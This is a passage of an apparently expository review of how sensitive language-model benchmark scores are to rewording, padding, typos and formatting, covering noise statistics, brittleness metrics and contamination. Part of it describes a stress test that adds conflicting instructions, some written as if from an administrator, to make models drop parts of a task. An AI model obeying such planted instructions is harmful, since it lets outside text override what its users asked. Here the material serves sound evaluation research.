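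Wang separates two kinds of noise. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, and data noise arises because the test contains one sample of questions and not another. For a single model,

total variance = variance of success rates between questions + average variance within questions.

Averaging over repeated runs reduces the second term, the prediction noise, but not the first. In the even-chance example, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 3 points. With ten runs of each version, the standard error falls to just under 1 point, so a drop of 2 points on those 200 items would be much harder to attribute to chance.

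Wang estimates how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when two models each solve about half of them. With one run each and no pairing, a gap has to reach 11 points to be significant. Pairing the results item by item lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Two wordings given to the same model should usually produce more similar results than two models do, so averaging will probably help at least as much in a stress test.

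Repeated runs can't make up for a narrow choice of problems, though. Golsefid's 4,473 tests all derive from 100 problems, and a model will tend to pass or fail variants of the same problem together. A margin of error calculated as if the tests were independent would be too small.

Wang also counts prompt formatting as a possible source of prediction noise. Averaging away the variation due to formatting makes sense when comparing two models, but a stress test is meant to measure it.

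### Splitting variance between items and prompts

Romanou and colleagues use a similar split to measure what they call brittleness. They record a 1 or a 0 for every combination of item and prompt version, then divide the variance of these results, Y, into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

The variation in a model's results has two parts. The first is how much items differ in their average result across versions, and the second is how much the result varies between versions of the same item. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. To score a model over several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues sum each part across the benchmarks before dividing. They score benchmarks the same way, summing each part across models, to find which tests depend most on the exact prompt.

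In the worked table, each of the 36 flipped items has a variance of 0.25 and the others have none, so the part of the variance due to the prompt is 36/200 × 0.25 = 0.045. The model is right in 79 per cent of its 400 answers, so the total variance is 0.79 × 0.21, or about 0.166. The brittleness score is 0.045 / 0.166, or about 27 per cent.

That 27 per cent may have nothing to do with the prompt, because the even-chance model should produce 36 flips on an unchanged test. With many versions instead of two, its score would rise to about 54 per cent, since two results often agree by luck, which hides some of the variation. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their appendix adds a third part for variation between runs of the same prompt. Measuring it requires several runs of each version, and they did only one, so they describe their prompt part as an upper bound. They ran Claude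 Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, which should keep the overestimate small for that model.

The score is also a ratio, so it can be high because the item part is low. A model that gets 196 of the 200 items right on both versions and flips on the other four has a brittleness score of about 50 per cent, nearly twice that of the model with 36 flips. Its few errors depend on the version, but it is the more reliable of the two. The prompt part, 0.005 against 0.045, gives a more useful comparison. Neither the score nor the prompt part shows whether the changes helped or hurt.

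### Instability and the worst-affected items

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, compare success rates instead of single answers. Their operator puts irrelevant text before a question. For item i, let Δᵢ be the model's success rate with the added text minus its success rate without it. Instability is the average size of this change over all N items, regardless of direction:

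instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|.

Worst-tail degradation is the average fall in success rate among the K per cent of items with the largest falls, with K set to 10 in the study. Suppose that out of ten items, one falls from 0.9 to 0.5, another rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the rest stay the same. The average score doesn't change, but instability is 8 points and worst-tail degradation is 40 points.

An item with a success rate of 0.9 under both conditions should add nothing to instability, even though single answers often flip. But the tester has to estimate both rates from samples, and the study takes only 20 responses without added text and 20 with it, two for each of ten texts. The two estimates for such an item would differ by 7 or 8 percentage points on average through chance alone. Because instability uses absolute values, these errors can't cancel across items.

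Zhang and colleagues estimate the resulting noise floor with a bootstrap, which reuses the original responses to simulate an experiment in which the added text has no effect. For each item, they draw at random, with replacement, from the responses given without added text to fill one simulated baseline group and ten simulated groups with added text. They compute both metrics from these groups, repeat the procedure 1,000 times, and subtract each metric's average simulated value from its observed value.

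Subtracting the noise floor, the amount that sampling alone would produce, roughly halved both scores for GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off on 500 questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. Observed instability was 4.6 points and its floor was 2.2, which leaves 2.4. Observed worst-tail degradation was 20.6 points and its floor was 10.6, which leaves 10.0.

Subtracting the noise floor probably removes too much. If an item's success rate really falls by 40 points, chance errors will overstate the fall about as often as they understate it, so they add little to the average and there is little to subtract. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their adjustment as a correction for the noise floor, not as an unbiased estimate of the text's effect.

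Worst-tail degradation is also subject to a selection effect, because the items that seem worst are partly there by chance. As a check, Zhang and colleagues split the responses in half, choose the worst items using one half, and measure the fall on those items using the other. They average the result over 200 random splits. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, this gives a fall of 12.0 points (95 per cent interval 5.8 to 18.4), reasonably close to the bootstrap estimate of 10.0. The measurement is unbiased for the chosen items, but a noisy ranking may still miss some of the items that the text harms most.

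The split also shows whether the same items change each time. If the changes were only noise, the two halves would be uncorrelated. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the correlation was 0.62, so much of the item-by-item pattern is repeatable.

### Scoring by severity

A single level of change may be too mild to cause trouble or too harsh to be informative. Golsefid's study of seven families of change at five levels tries to locate where a model starts to fail. It uses two metrics for this. Stability is accuracy weighted by the amount of text changed:

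Stability = Σ (cᵢ × sᵢ) / Σ sᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and sᵢ is the share of characters changed. If a model solves a test with s = 0.1 and fails one with s = 0.4, its accuracy is 50 per cent but its Stability is only 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Stability well below accuracy means that the failures are mostly on the heavily changed items.

The Collapse Point is the lowest level at which accuracy drops below 80 per cent of the model's own baseline:

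Collapse Point = min{k : acc(L_k) < 0.80 × acc(L₀)}.

L₀ is the original test, which each model answers three times to give a steadier baseline. GPT-4o mini has a baseline of 89.3 per cent and a threshold of 71.4 per cent.

Golsefid tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini, all older than the current leading models. The prompts contained no worked examples, and the temperature was zero except for o4-mini, which doesn't support that setting. The table gives Stability for the six families that preserve the answer, with the Collapse Point in brackets where there is one.

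| Family | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems (accuracy) | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Rephrasing | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Typos and other noise | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 (level 2) |
| Formatting | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 (level 1) | 0.729 |
| Extra padding | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 (level 3) | 0.776 |
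| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 (level 5) | 0.740 (level 5) | 0.692 (level 2) | 0.561 (level 4) |

No model collapsed under rephrasing or reformatting. GPT-4o mini collapsed when the problem contained irrelevant sentences or padding. Phi-4-mini, which is weaker overall, did not, but it collapsed when the text contained typos. A single average over the six families would hide this contrast. All four models collapsed under conflicting instructions, though the two stronger ones did so only at the highest level, where the added text is written as if it had an administrator's authority.

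Comparisons between the models need some caution. Golsefid reports that o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash returned only a final answer, while the other two wrote out their working, and the prompt for Phi-4-mini asked for a different answer format. Phi-4-mini's Stability with padding is higher than its baseline accuracy. Padding may have helped, but problems with more variants count for more, which could also raise the figure if those problems are easier.

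The Collapse Point depends on an arbitrary threshold. o4-mini's error rate could rise tenfold, from 2 to 20 per cent, without counting as a collapse. Noise can also trigger a collapse, because a dip below the threshold at any one level is enough. If GPT-4o mini's true accuracy were 75 per cent at all five levels, with 120 independent tests at each, its measured accuracy would still fall below 71.4 per cent on at least one level more than 60 per cent of the time. A tester could guard against this by also requiring accuracy to stay below the threshold at the next level.

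Stability has a more basic weakness: it relies on the share of characters changed, which would count a question put in capitals as heavily altered. *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?* provides direct evidence of the problem by comparing changes to wording, such as paraphrases and synonyms, with changes to presentation, such as formatting and reordering, across ten models and three benchmarks. When the two kinds were matched for severity, wording changes altered the final answer 19.7 percentage points more often on average, and they had the larger effect in 64 of 68 combinations of conditions. If equal amounts of change have such different effects, a Stability of 0.9 for formatting doesn't represent the same achievement as 0.9 for rephrasing.

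The weighting is particularly odd for conflicting instructions. Suppose a tester adds a sentence to the shop problem about 12 boxes of paper. Adding "Ignore the delivery charge." gives a text change of s = 0.12, while adding "Perhaps you could consider whether the delivery charge really needs to be part of the total." gives s = 0.32. The order is more severe than the suggestion on Golsefid's own scale, but Stability gives the suggestion more than twice the weight because it is longer.

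Golsefid computes similarity by counting matching characters with SequenceMatcher, from Python's standard library. According to the Python documentation, SequenceMatcher by default treats very common characters as junk once a text reaches 200 characters. In English prose, that includes most letters. Many word problems are longer than 200 characters, so their measured severity may partly depend on their length unless the programmer switches this setting off.

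Golsefid's combined curve has a different flaw, which is that averaging all seven families at each level hides which ones caused a drop in accuracy. On this curve, o4-mini falls from 98 per cent on the original problems to 65 per cent at level 5, and GPT-4o mini falls from 89 to 41. But in the family of unanswerable questions, level 5 consists of questions with an impossible premise, and the three larger models flagged only 7 or 8 per cent of these. The level 5 average therefore combines these questions, which nearly all the models failed, with strong rewording, which did not make any model's accuracy collapse. If a third of the tests at a level had 7 per cent accuracy and the rest had 94, the average would be 65. Golsefid attributes the sharp fall to the impossible questions, but a reader who saw only the combined curve would conclude that heavy rewording had caused it. It is therefore better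 to use the separate curves for each family.

### Average, range or worst case

A tester who runs a model on six versions of a benchmark gets six scores and has to decide how to report them. The average estimates the model's score on a version picked at random from the six. The range, from best score to worst, shows how much a published result could depend on the choice of version. The worst case is more useful where any failure would be serious, or where people can keep rewording a request until the model gets it wrong.

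The average drop in score across edits and the drop from the most harmful edit can differ a good deal. When Romanou and colleagues applied six word-level edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by 3.2 points averaged over the edits, but by 6.5 points for the most harmful one, which inserted runs of spaces.

Adding a seventh edit could lower the worst-case score or leave it unchanged, but could never raise it. Even harmless edits tend to lower it, because scores vary by chance. For the even-chance model on 200 items, the standard deviation between runs is about 2.1 points. On average, the lowest of three runs will be about 1.8 points below the mean, the lowest of six about 2.7, and the lowest of a hundred about 5.3. A worst-case score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many versions were tried.

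Romanou and colleagues try six word-level edits but only three edits in each of their other groups, so the groups' worst drops are not quite comparable. One fix is to take every set of three word-level edits, find the worst drop in each set, and average the results. For Claude Opus 4.5, this lowers the worst word-level drop from 6.5 points to about 5.4. The worst drops in the other groups were all below 2 points, so the word-level edits are still the most harmful.

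Significance tests have a similar problem because, at the 5 per cent level, 20 tests of harmless changes will produce one false alarm on average. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* corrects for this across all 40 of its tests with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 40, the next by 39, and so on. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no real effect. The study also distinguishes comparisons that the researchers planned in writing before the main runs from those they added later.

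"Worst case" can also refer either to the whole test or to each item. In the first sense, it is the lowest overall score on any one version of the test. In the second, an item counts as correct only if the model gets every version of it right. Suppose a test has 200 items, each in five versions, and the model has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly each time, whichever version it sees. The first method gives a score of about 87.5 per cent and the second gives about 59 per cent.

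## Does rephrasing a question change the score?

Rephrasing alone usually changes a benchmark score very little. When Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the questions in six benchmarks, seven of the eight models they tested lost at most 1.2 percentage points, and two of those seven gained. The eighth, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, lost up to 5.7 points. Reports of much larger drops often count other edits as rephrasing, so it helps to separate out those edits first.

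| Edit | The shop problem after the edit |
|---|---|
| Synonyms | "A store purchases 12 packs of paper at 8 euros each and pays 15 euros for shipping. What is the overall cost?" |
| Sentence structure | "12 boxes of paper are bought by a shop at 8 euros each, and 15 euros are paid for delivery. What is the total cost?" |
| Free paraphrase | "How much does a shop spend altogether on 12 boxes of paper costing 8 euros each, if delivery adds 15 euros?" |
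| Typing errors | "A shpo buys 12 boxse of paper at 8 euros each and pasy 15 euros for delivery. What is the total cost?" |
| Padding | The original question with five quotation marks before it and five after it |
| Reordering | "A shop pays 15 euros for delivery and buys 12 boxes of paper at 8 euros each. What is the total cost?" |

Only the first three edits rephrase the question. Typing errors damage the text, padding adds meaningless characters, and reordering moves the statements without changing their words. Typing errors can also split a word into unfamiliar tokens, which *Same Meaning, Different Scores* mentions as a plausible reason such small changes do so much harm.

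Two influential papers from 2024 changed the text around the question more than the question itself, so their results don't show what happens when only the question changes. Sclar, Choi and colleagues, who introduced the FormatSpread method, varied features such as capital letters, spacing and the labels on answer options. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) describes the resulting shifts in accuracy as tens of points. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, in *State of What Art?*, found that paraphrasing a task's instructions could change which of two models scored higher.

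### What Brittlebench found

Romanou and colleagues posted Brittlebench in March 2026 and revised it in October. Its main results come from applying 15 edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (57 academic subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (very difficult science). Claude Opus 4.5 ran at temperature zero, and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. The other six models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

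GPT-4o wrote three paraphrases of each question: one changed the words, one changed the sentence structure, and one followed no particular rule. The six word-level edits were typos, deleted common words, merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation and runs of spaces. Padding edits added five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text. A fourth group of edits added a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanation of the question.

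The table shows each model's average score on the original questions and how many percentage points it dropped under the worst edit in each group. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Original score | Paraphrase | Word-level edits | Padding | Added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 0.38 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 5.66 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 |
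| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 | 0.49 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50 | 0.60 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71 | 1.18 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 0.88 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | none | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | none | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 |

For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst paraphrase lowered the score by 0.38 points and the worst word-level edit lowered it by 6.49. There were more word-level edits than paraphrases, but that accounts for only about one point of the difference. The 95 per cent intervals, 0.0 to 1.5 for paraphrases and 4.2 to 10.1 for word-level edits, do not overlap. Romanou and colleagues computed these intervals by resampling the six benchmarks, so the intervals reflect how much the drop varies between benchmarks, not how much it would vary if someone reran the same test.

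All three paraphrases raised the scores of the two Llama 3.1 models, by 1.8 to 3.2 points. This fits the suspicion that GPT-4o sometimes makes a question easier when rephrasing it. But when the prompt also contained worked examples, the same kinds of paraphrase lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 3.3 to 4.3 points, so whether paraphrasing raises or lowers a score can depend on the setting.

GPT-5's losses are harder to explain. It lost at least 3.5 points under every edit except padding. Putting spaces around punctuation lowered its score by 3.7 points, while no other model lost more than 1.1. A lucky run on the original questions is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-5 scored within a point of that run on all three padded versions. Memorisation of the original wording is also doubtful, because a persona or an emotional appeal should then have done little harm, but each lowered the score by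 about 4 points. With only one run of each version, the cause is hard to identify.

Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and describe its results as a lower bound on its performance. This setting evidently doesn't show GPT-5 at its best, since Qwen3-4B, a very small model, outscored it on the original questions. The researchers tested the effect of reasoning only on Claude Opus 4.5, and only with three word-level edits. Asking Claude to reason step by step reduced the average drop in score from 2.8 points to 2.4.

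Brittlebench's larger figures mostly concern edits other than paraphrasing. Drops of about 21 per cent, the size mentioned in the abstract, come from quotation marks around the text or from programming tasks. Applying two edits in succession cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU score by as much as 45 per cent. The brittleness scores, which estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt, are about a half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. These scores combine all 15 edits, so they can't isolate the effect of paraphrasing.

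### Synonyms and answer options

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* appears to contradict Brittlebench. It tested 23 models on MMLU without worked examples and found that replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, while changing sentence structure lowered it by 1.6. The drop from synonyms was statistically significant for 22 of the 23 models.

Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. Replacing words with synonyms lowered its MMLU score by 9.3 points here, but the word-changing paraphrases in Brittlebench lowered its score by only 0.8. The drops from changing sentence structure were much closer, at 1.6 and 0.9 points. Brittlebench averages over six benchmarks rather than using MMLU alone, but that seems unlikely to account for an elevenfold difference in the effect of changing words.

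A more likely reason is that *Same Meaning, Different Scores* also replaced words in the answer options with synonyms. In its example, the question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The edit changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and another option from "Homeostatic regulation" to "Equilibrium regulation". The model that wrote the synonyms had instructions to preserve specialist terms, but it changed the name of Maslow's theory. A student who knows the theory could probably still guess the answer, but the question is harder.

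The pattern across models would also fit a test in which the synonyms made some questions unanswerable. Suppose they reduced every model to guessing among four options on 17 per cent of the questions. A model that scored 86 per cent would lose about 10 points, and one that scored 39 per cent would lose about 2. GPT-OSS-120b, which scored 86.1, lost 9.7 points, and Gemma 3 1B, which scored 38.8, lost 2.7. Larger models lost more on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and drop, and this could be because they had more correct answers to lose. A real dependence on familiar terms would produce much the same pattern, so the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

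On the other two benchmarks, the effects of changing synonyms and changing sentence structure were closer. In SQuAD, models find an answer in a passage, and the editing model had to leave the answer's words in the passage unchanged. Changing synonyms lowered scores by 3.4 points and changing sentence structure by 2.7, on a measure of word overlap. On AMEGA, a set of clinical questions scored out of 50, the drops were 1.25 and 0.54 points. Larger models tended to lose less than smaller ones on both benchmarks, so the MMLU result doesn't support a general rule that larger models are more sensitive to rephrasing.

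Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, without changing the answer options. They then had 34 models answer every version without worked examples. On average, a model changed its answer at least once on 15 to 30 per cent of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Part of that is expected, because six versions of a question give a model five chances to change its answer.

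Lunardi and colleagues tested whether scores fell by building 1,000 mixed versions of each benchmark, choosing one of the six wordings at random for each question. For 28 of the 34 models on MMLU, the score on the original wording was above the middle half of the scores on the mixed versions. It was within that range for five models and below it for one. Scores clearly tended to fall, but these counts don't measure by how much. If wording decided whether a model was right on a fifth of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, with even odds of a correct answer on each, the middle half of its scores would span only about a quarter of a percentage point. A model could therefore be one of the 28 after losing a few tenths of a point.

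The results also show that a model can be consistent without being accurate. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.51). Several of the weakest models scored exactly what a program would score by always choosing the same option, and such a program would be perfectly consistent. Among larger models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.79).

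### Do the rankings change?

Romanou and colleagues report that a single edit changed the ranking of the models in 63 per cent of cases. This figure covers all the kinds of edit but only the six open-weight models, which they ranked separately on each benchmark. A ranking counts as changed even if only two neighbouring models swap places.

Their rank correlations show more clearly how much the order changed. A Spearman correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and with six models, one swap between neighbours lowers it to 0.94. Without worked examples, the three paraphrases averaged between 0.84 and 0.89, equivalent to two or three such swaps. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks averaged 0.67 and 0.63, or about six swaps. Rerunning the original test would probably also produce some swaps, because models with close scores can change places by chance.

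Averaging over the six benchmarks removes most of the changes in ranking. Under each of the three paraphrases, the only change in the order of the eight models is that Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, whose original scores were less than two points apart, swap places. Paraphrasing therefore gives reason to doubt a narrow lead on one benchmark, but much less reason to doubt a ten-point lead on an average of several.

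Lunardi and colleagues found that the ranking of their 34 models barely changed on any of the six benchmarks, with Kendall's τ above 0.9 on each. This is consistent with the 63 per cent figure because the models' average scores ranged from 24 to 87 per cent. Most pairs were too far apart to swap places, and a few swaps barely lower τ.

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, synonyms lowered MMLU scores far more than any paraphrase did in most of Brittlebench, but only two or three of the 253 pairs of models changed order (τ = 0.98). Sentence structure had a smaller effect on SQuAD scores, but about 16 pairs changed order (τ = 0.87). A small drop that varies between models can change the ranking more than a large drop that is similar for all of them.

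### When the order of the statements changes

Multiple-choice questions are too short to rearrange much. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) used long scheduling problems, such as assigning nurses to shifts or jobs to machines. Templates turned each problem into ordinary language, and a program checked whether the model's schedule obeyed all the rules. Each problem could be reworded, be given a different theme or have its rules reordered without changing which schedules were valid.

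Thirteen models answered 470 problems in each version. Sharma and Sharma measured how many rules a model broke per assignment in its schedule, and how much this rate changed from the plain version. The median change was 0.045 for reordering and 0.031 for paraphrasing. To estimate noise, they compared several random renderings of the same kind, such as three different shuffles of the rules. The effect of reordering exceeded this noise for five models: Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4. The effect of paraphrasing exceeded it only for Llama 4 Maverick.

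This noise band reflects differences between paraphrases, so if a model is sensitive to wording in general, the band will be wider than the noise from repeating an unchanged prompt. A result within the band means that switching from the plain version to a paraphrase had about as much effect as switching between paraphrases. As Sharma and Sharma point out, this doesn't establish that paraphrasing has no effect. The paraphrases also came from templates, so they are probably more regular than what people would write.

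Medians hide some of the effect on the best models. For GPT-5.5, the median change from reordering was zero, and the study records no effect. But GPT-5.5 produced valid schedules for 84 per cent of the plain problems, so it probably broke no rules in either version of most problems. The median would then be zero even if reordering caused errors in many of the others. When order, theme and wording varied together, GPT-5.5's share of valid schedules fell to 61.5 per cent. The average for all 13 models fell from 26.1 to 21.5 per cent.

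The newest OpenAI model in any of these studies is the 23 April 2026 version of GPT-5.5. None of the studies tested a model released in the second half of 2026, so they don't show how sensitive the latest models are to rephrasing.

### Rewording a task for an agent

Zhang and Guo found almost the opposite about order. They tested agents, meaning models that work through a problem in several steps and may take actions along the way. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the final answer more often than reordering, formatting changes and irrelevant sentences did, by 19.7 percentage points. *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?* reports the same gap, so the two papers presumably describe the same experiment.

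Their measure counts any answer that differs from the agent's original one, including a change from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another. It can therefore be large even when accuracy doesn't drop. The tasks also differ, because a grade-school problem has only a few statements to reorder and a SCHEDBench problem can have hundreds.

There are stronger reasons for caution about the size of the gap. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, wrote most of the paraphrases and synonyms, and Qwen2.5-7B checked them. Fixed rules made the other edits. Any change of meaning that the checker missed could count as inconsistency in the agent. The gap averaged 19.7 points across all 68 combinations of model, benchmark and method, but only 11.1 points across the 48 that didn't test a Qwen model. It must therefore have averaged about 40 points across the 20 that did.

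A later test on Qwen2.5-14B, which wasn't in the original group, used 200 questions for each combination. The gap averaged only 1.1 points in the four combinations where Zhang and Guo had predicted one, and 0.4 in the other two. When a different model rejudged a sample of the original decisions, paraphrases and synonyms had the larger effect in only 20 of 36 combinations. They may still have the larger effect on agents in general, but 19.7 points is probably a poor estimate of the difference.

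### Does strict marking create the effect?

*Flaw or Artifact? Rethinking Prompt Sensitivity in Evaluating LLMs* challenges much of this research by arguing that rigid answer matching may create much of the sensitivity that researchers measure. One wording of the shop problem might lead a model to answer "111", and another might lead it to answer "The shop pays 111 euros in total". A marking program that accepts only "111" would mark the second answer wrong, even though both are correct.

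Rephrasing a question can change the score. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury asked eight small open-weight models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and answer in JSON. They wrote the instructions in four ways and ran each version three times. The share of Llama 3 8B's responses that contained readable JSON fell from 94.7 per cent with the first wording to 14.8 per cent with one of the paraphrases. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 98.6 to 31.2 per cent.

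Maiti and Chowdhury also looked for the category anywhere in the response, even if the JSON was broken. By this measure, both models usually chose the same category under every wording, often in more than 90 per cent of cases. Marking only readable JSON would have made it look as if their ability to classify news had collapsed. By contrast, Mistral 7B produced readable JSON at least 96 per cent of the time with all four wordings, while Olmo 3 7B was inconsistent in both its categories and its format.

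Some of Brittlebench's results look like marking failures too. Romanou and colleagues told models to put the letter of their answer inside a tag, and a program read only the tag's contents. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.1 per cent on the original questions and 10.7 per cent when quotation marks surrounded the text. Guessing among four options would give about 25 per cent, so many of the model's responses probably had no answer the program could read.

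Scores on the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K may also depend on how a model presents its answers. Llama 3.3 70B solved only 53.8 per cent of the original problems, while the much smaller Phi-4-mini solved 72.3 per cent of Golsefid's set of similar problems. Adding a persona or other text to the prompt raised Llama's score to 65.6 per cent. This probably didn't improve its arithmetic, but it could easily have changed how the model presented its answers.

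The experiment on Claude's reasoning partly tests the effect of unreadable answers, because it excluded questions where the program couldn't find an answer. When Claude answered without step-by-step reasoning, typos, deleted words and runs of spaces lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 5.1 points in the main results. Unreadable answers may explain some of the difference, but weighting could also explain much of it. The 2.8-point average seems to count every question equally, which gives more weight to large benchmarks such as MMLU, where typos lowered Claude's accuracy by only about 2 points.

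*Same Meaning, Different Scores* marked the same SQuAD answers in three ways. Averaged over its 23 models, replacing words with synonyms lowered scores by 4.2 points when the answer had to match exactly, 3.4 when overlapping words earned partial credit, and 1.8 on a measure of similarity in meaning. The smaller drop in similarity is only weak evidence that strict marking causes much of the effect. The similarity measure gives generous credit for wrong answers, so a real loss of accuracy would also look smaller on it. Gemma 3 270M, for example, matched the gold answer on only 21 per cent of the original questions but had an average similarity of 61.

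In other cases, the marking is strict but the failure is real. On HumanEval, where the marking program runs the code a model writes, word-level edits cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2 per cent to 0.9 per cent. The model copied broken words from the prompt into its code, as in `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`. The reasoning may be sound, but the code doesn't run, and marking it more leniently wouldn't help anyone who needed to use it.

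Sharma and Sharma provide the clearest evidence against the objection that strict marking causes the score changes. Their program checks whether a schedule obeys the rules, so any valid schedule passes, even if it differs from the reference solution. Reordering the rules made almost no difference to how many of the required assignments the models produced, which suggests that the program could still read the responses, but it did change how many rules the schedules broke. Strict marking probably explains much of the effect of padding and of reworded instructions on small models, but it doesn't explain these errors. For paraphrased questions, most of the drops in Brittlebench are too small to need much explanation. GPT-5's loss of 5.66 points is the main exception, and counting its unreadable responses separately from its wrong ones would show how much of that loss came from the marking.

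## Does a lower score after rewording prove memorisation?

A lower score after rewording doesn't prove that a model has memorised the test. Memorisation is one possible cause, because most benchmarks are public and developers train models on huge amounts of internet text. A model may therefore have read the questions and know their exact wording, an advantage that rewording should remove. But rewording can also lower a score for other reasons, and some kinds of memory survive it, so the size of the drop doesn't show how much of the score came from memory.

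Contamination means that a model's training data contained test items or text that closely resembles them. If the data contained the shop problem about 12 boxes of paper, the model may remember the answer, 111, or the procedure of multiplying the number of boxes by the price and adding the delivery charge. Or it may remember nothing about this problem but cope better with phrasing typical of the test. Changes to the problem affect the model's performance differently depending on which of these it learned.

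| Changed problem | Correct answer | Model that remembers the answer | Model that remembers the procedure | Model that relies on familiar phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same quantities, new wording | 111 | Right if it still recognises the problem | Right if it still recognises the type | May fail |
| 20 boxes at 7 euros, 10 euros for delivery | 150 | Wrong, perhaps 111 | Right | Little affected |
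| Delivery costs 15 euros for every four boxes | 141 | Wrong, perhaps 111 | Wrong, perhaps 111 | Little affected |

An answer of 111 to the second problem would be strong evidence of memorisation, because nothing in the new numbers leads to 111. The same answer to the third would be weaker evidence, because a model that had never seen the original could reach it by overlooking "for every four boxes".

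### Comparing seen and unseen items

A lower score after rewording has at least four possible causes other than memorisation. The new version may be harder, the marking program may reject correct answers, the difference may be noise, or unfamiliar wording may lower the model's score on any question, including ones it has never seen.

The most direct way to separate these from memory is to reword a second set of items that the model can't have seen, using the same operator and the same marking. Evaluators can write these items after the model's training has ended or keep them private. Then

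effect of having seen the items = drop on the suspect items − drop on the unseen items.

Suppose rewording lowers a model's score from 90 to 82 per cent on a public test and from 85 to 79 per cent on unseen items. Memory can't help with the unseen items, so it could explain only the 2 points by which the drop on the public test is larger. If the items in the two sets are similar, a clumsy paraphraser or a strict marking program should affect both scores about equally, so comparing the drops largely removes its effect.

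The noise doesn't cancel, though. With 300 items in each set and flips on 18 per cent of them, the standard error of this difference is about 3.4 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 3,500 items per set, which may be why few evaluators run the comparison.

### Paraphrasing without unseen items

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) used real rephrasing but had no unseen items. It took 300 questions from the easier part of the ARC science benchmark and 299 from the harder part. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small open-weight models, each answered questions that the other had paraphrased. The answer options kept their original wording, the temperature was zero, and the prompts contained no worked examples.

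| Model answering | Questions | Original accuracy | Accuracy after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Easier | 90 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harder | 89 | 83 |
| Mistral-7B | Easier | 84 | 74 |
| Mistral-7B | Harder | 75 | 69 |

The study reports no significance test, but noise can't easily explain the largest drop. Mistral got about 30 fewer of the easier questions right after rewording. Even if it got no question wrong in both versions, which would give the most changed results possible, McNemar's statistic would be about 30²/126, or 7, well above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84.

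The other explanations remain open. The automatic checks required a paraphrase to be non-empty, different from the original and long enough, but didn't test its meaning. Navarro Carranza found by inspection that some paraphrases added or left out information, and attributes some of the errors to the rigid answer format. The study also didn't check the models' training data for ARC questions. It concludes, with suitable caution, that high scores may partly reflect memorisation or a reliance on surface patterns.

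The much larger study by Lunardi and colleagues provides slight evidence against memorisation as the main cause. They paraphrased questions from both the training and test portions of their benchmarks and found similar patterns of variation in the answers. Developers may train on the training questions but are supposed to avoid the test questions, so if memorisation were the main cause, rewording should have affected answers to the training questions more. But both portions are public, and the models may have seen both.

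### Newly written problems

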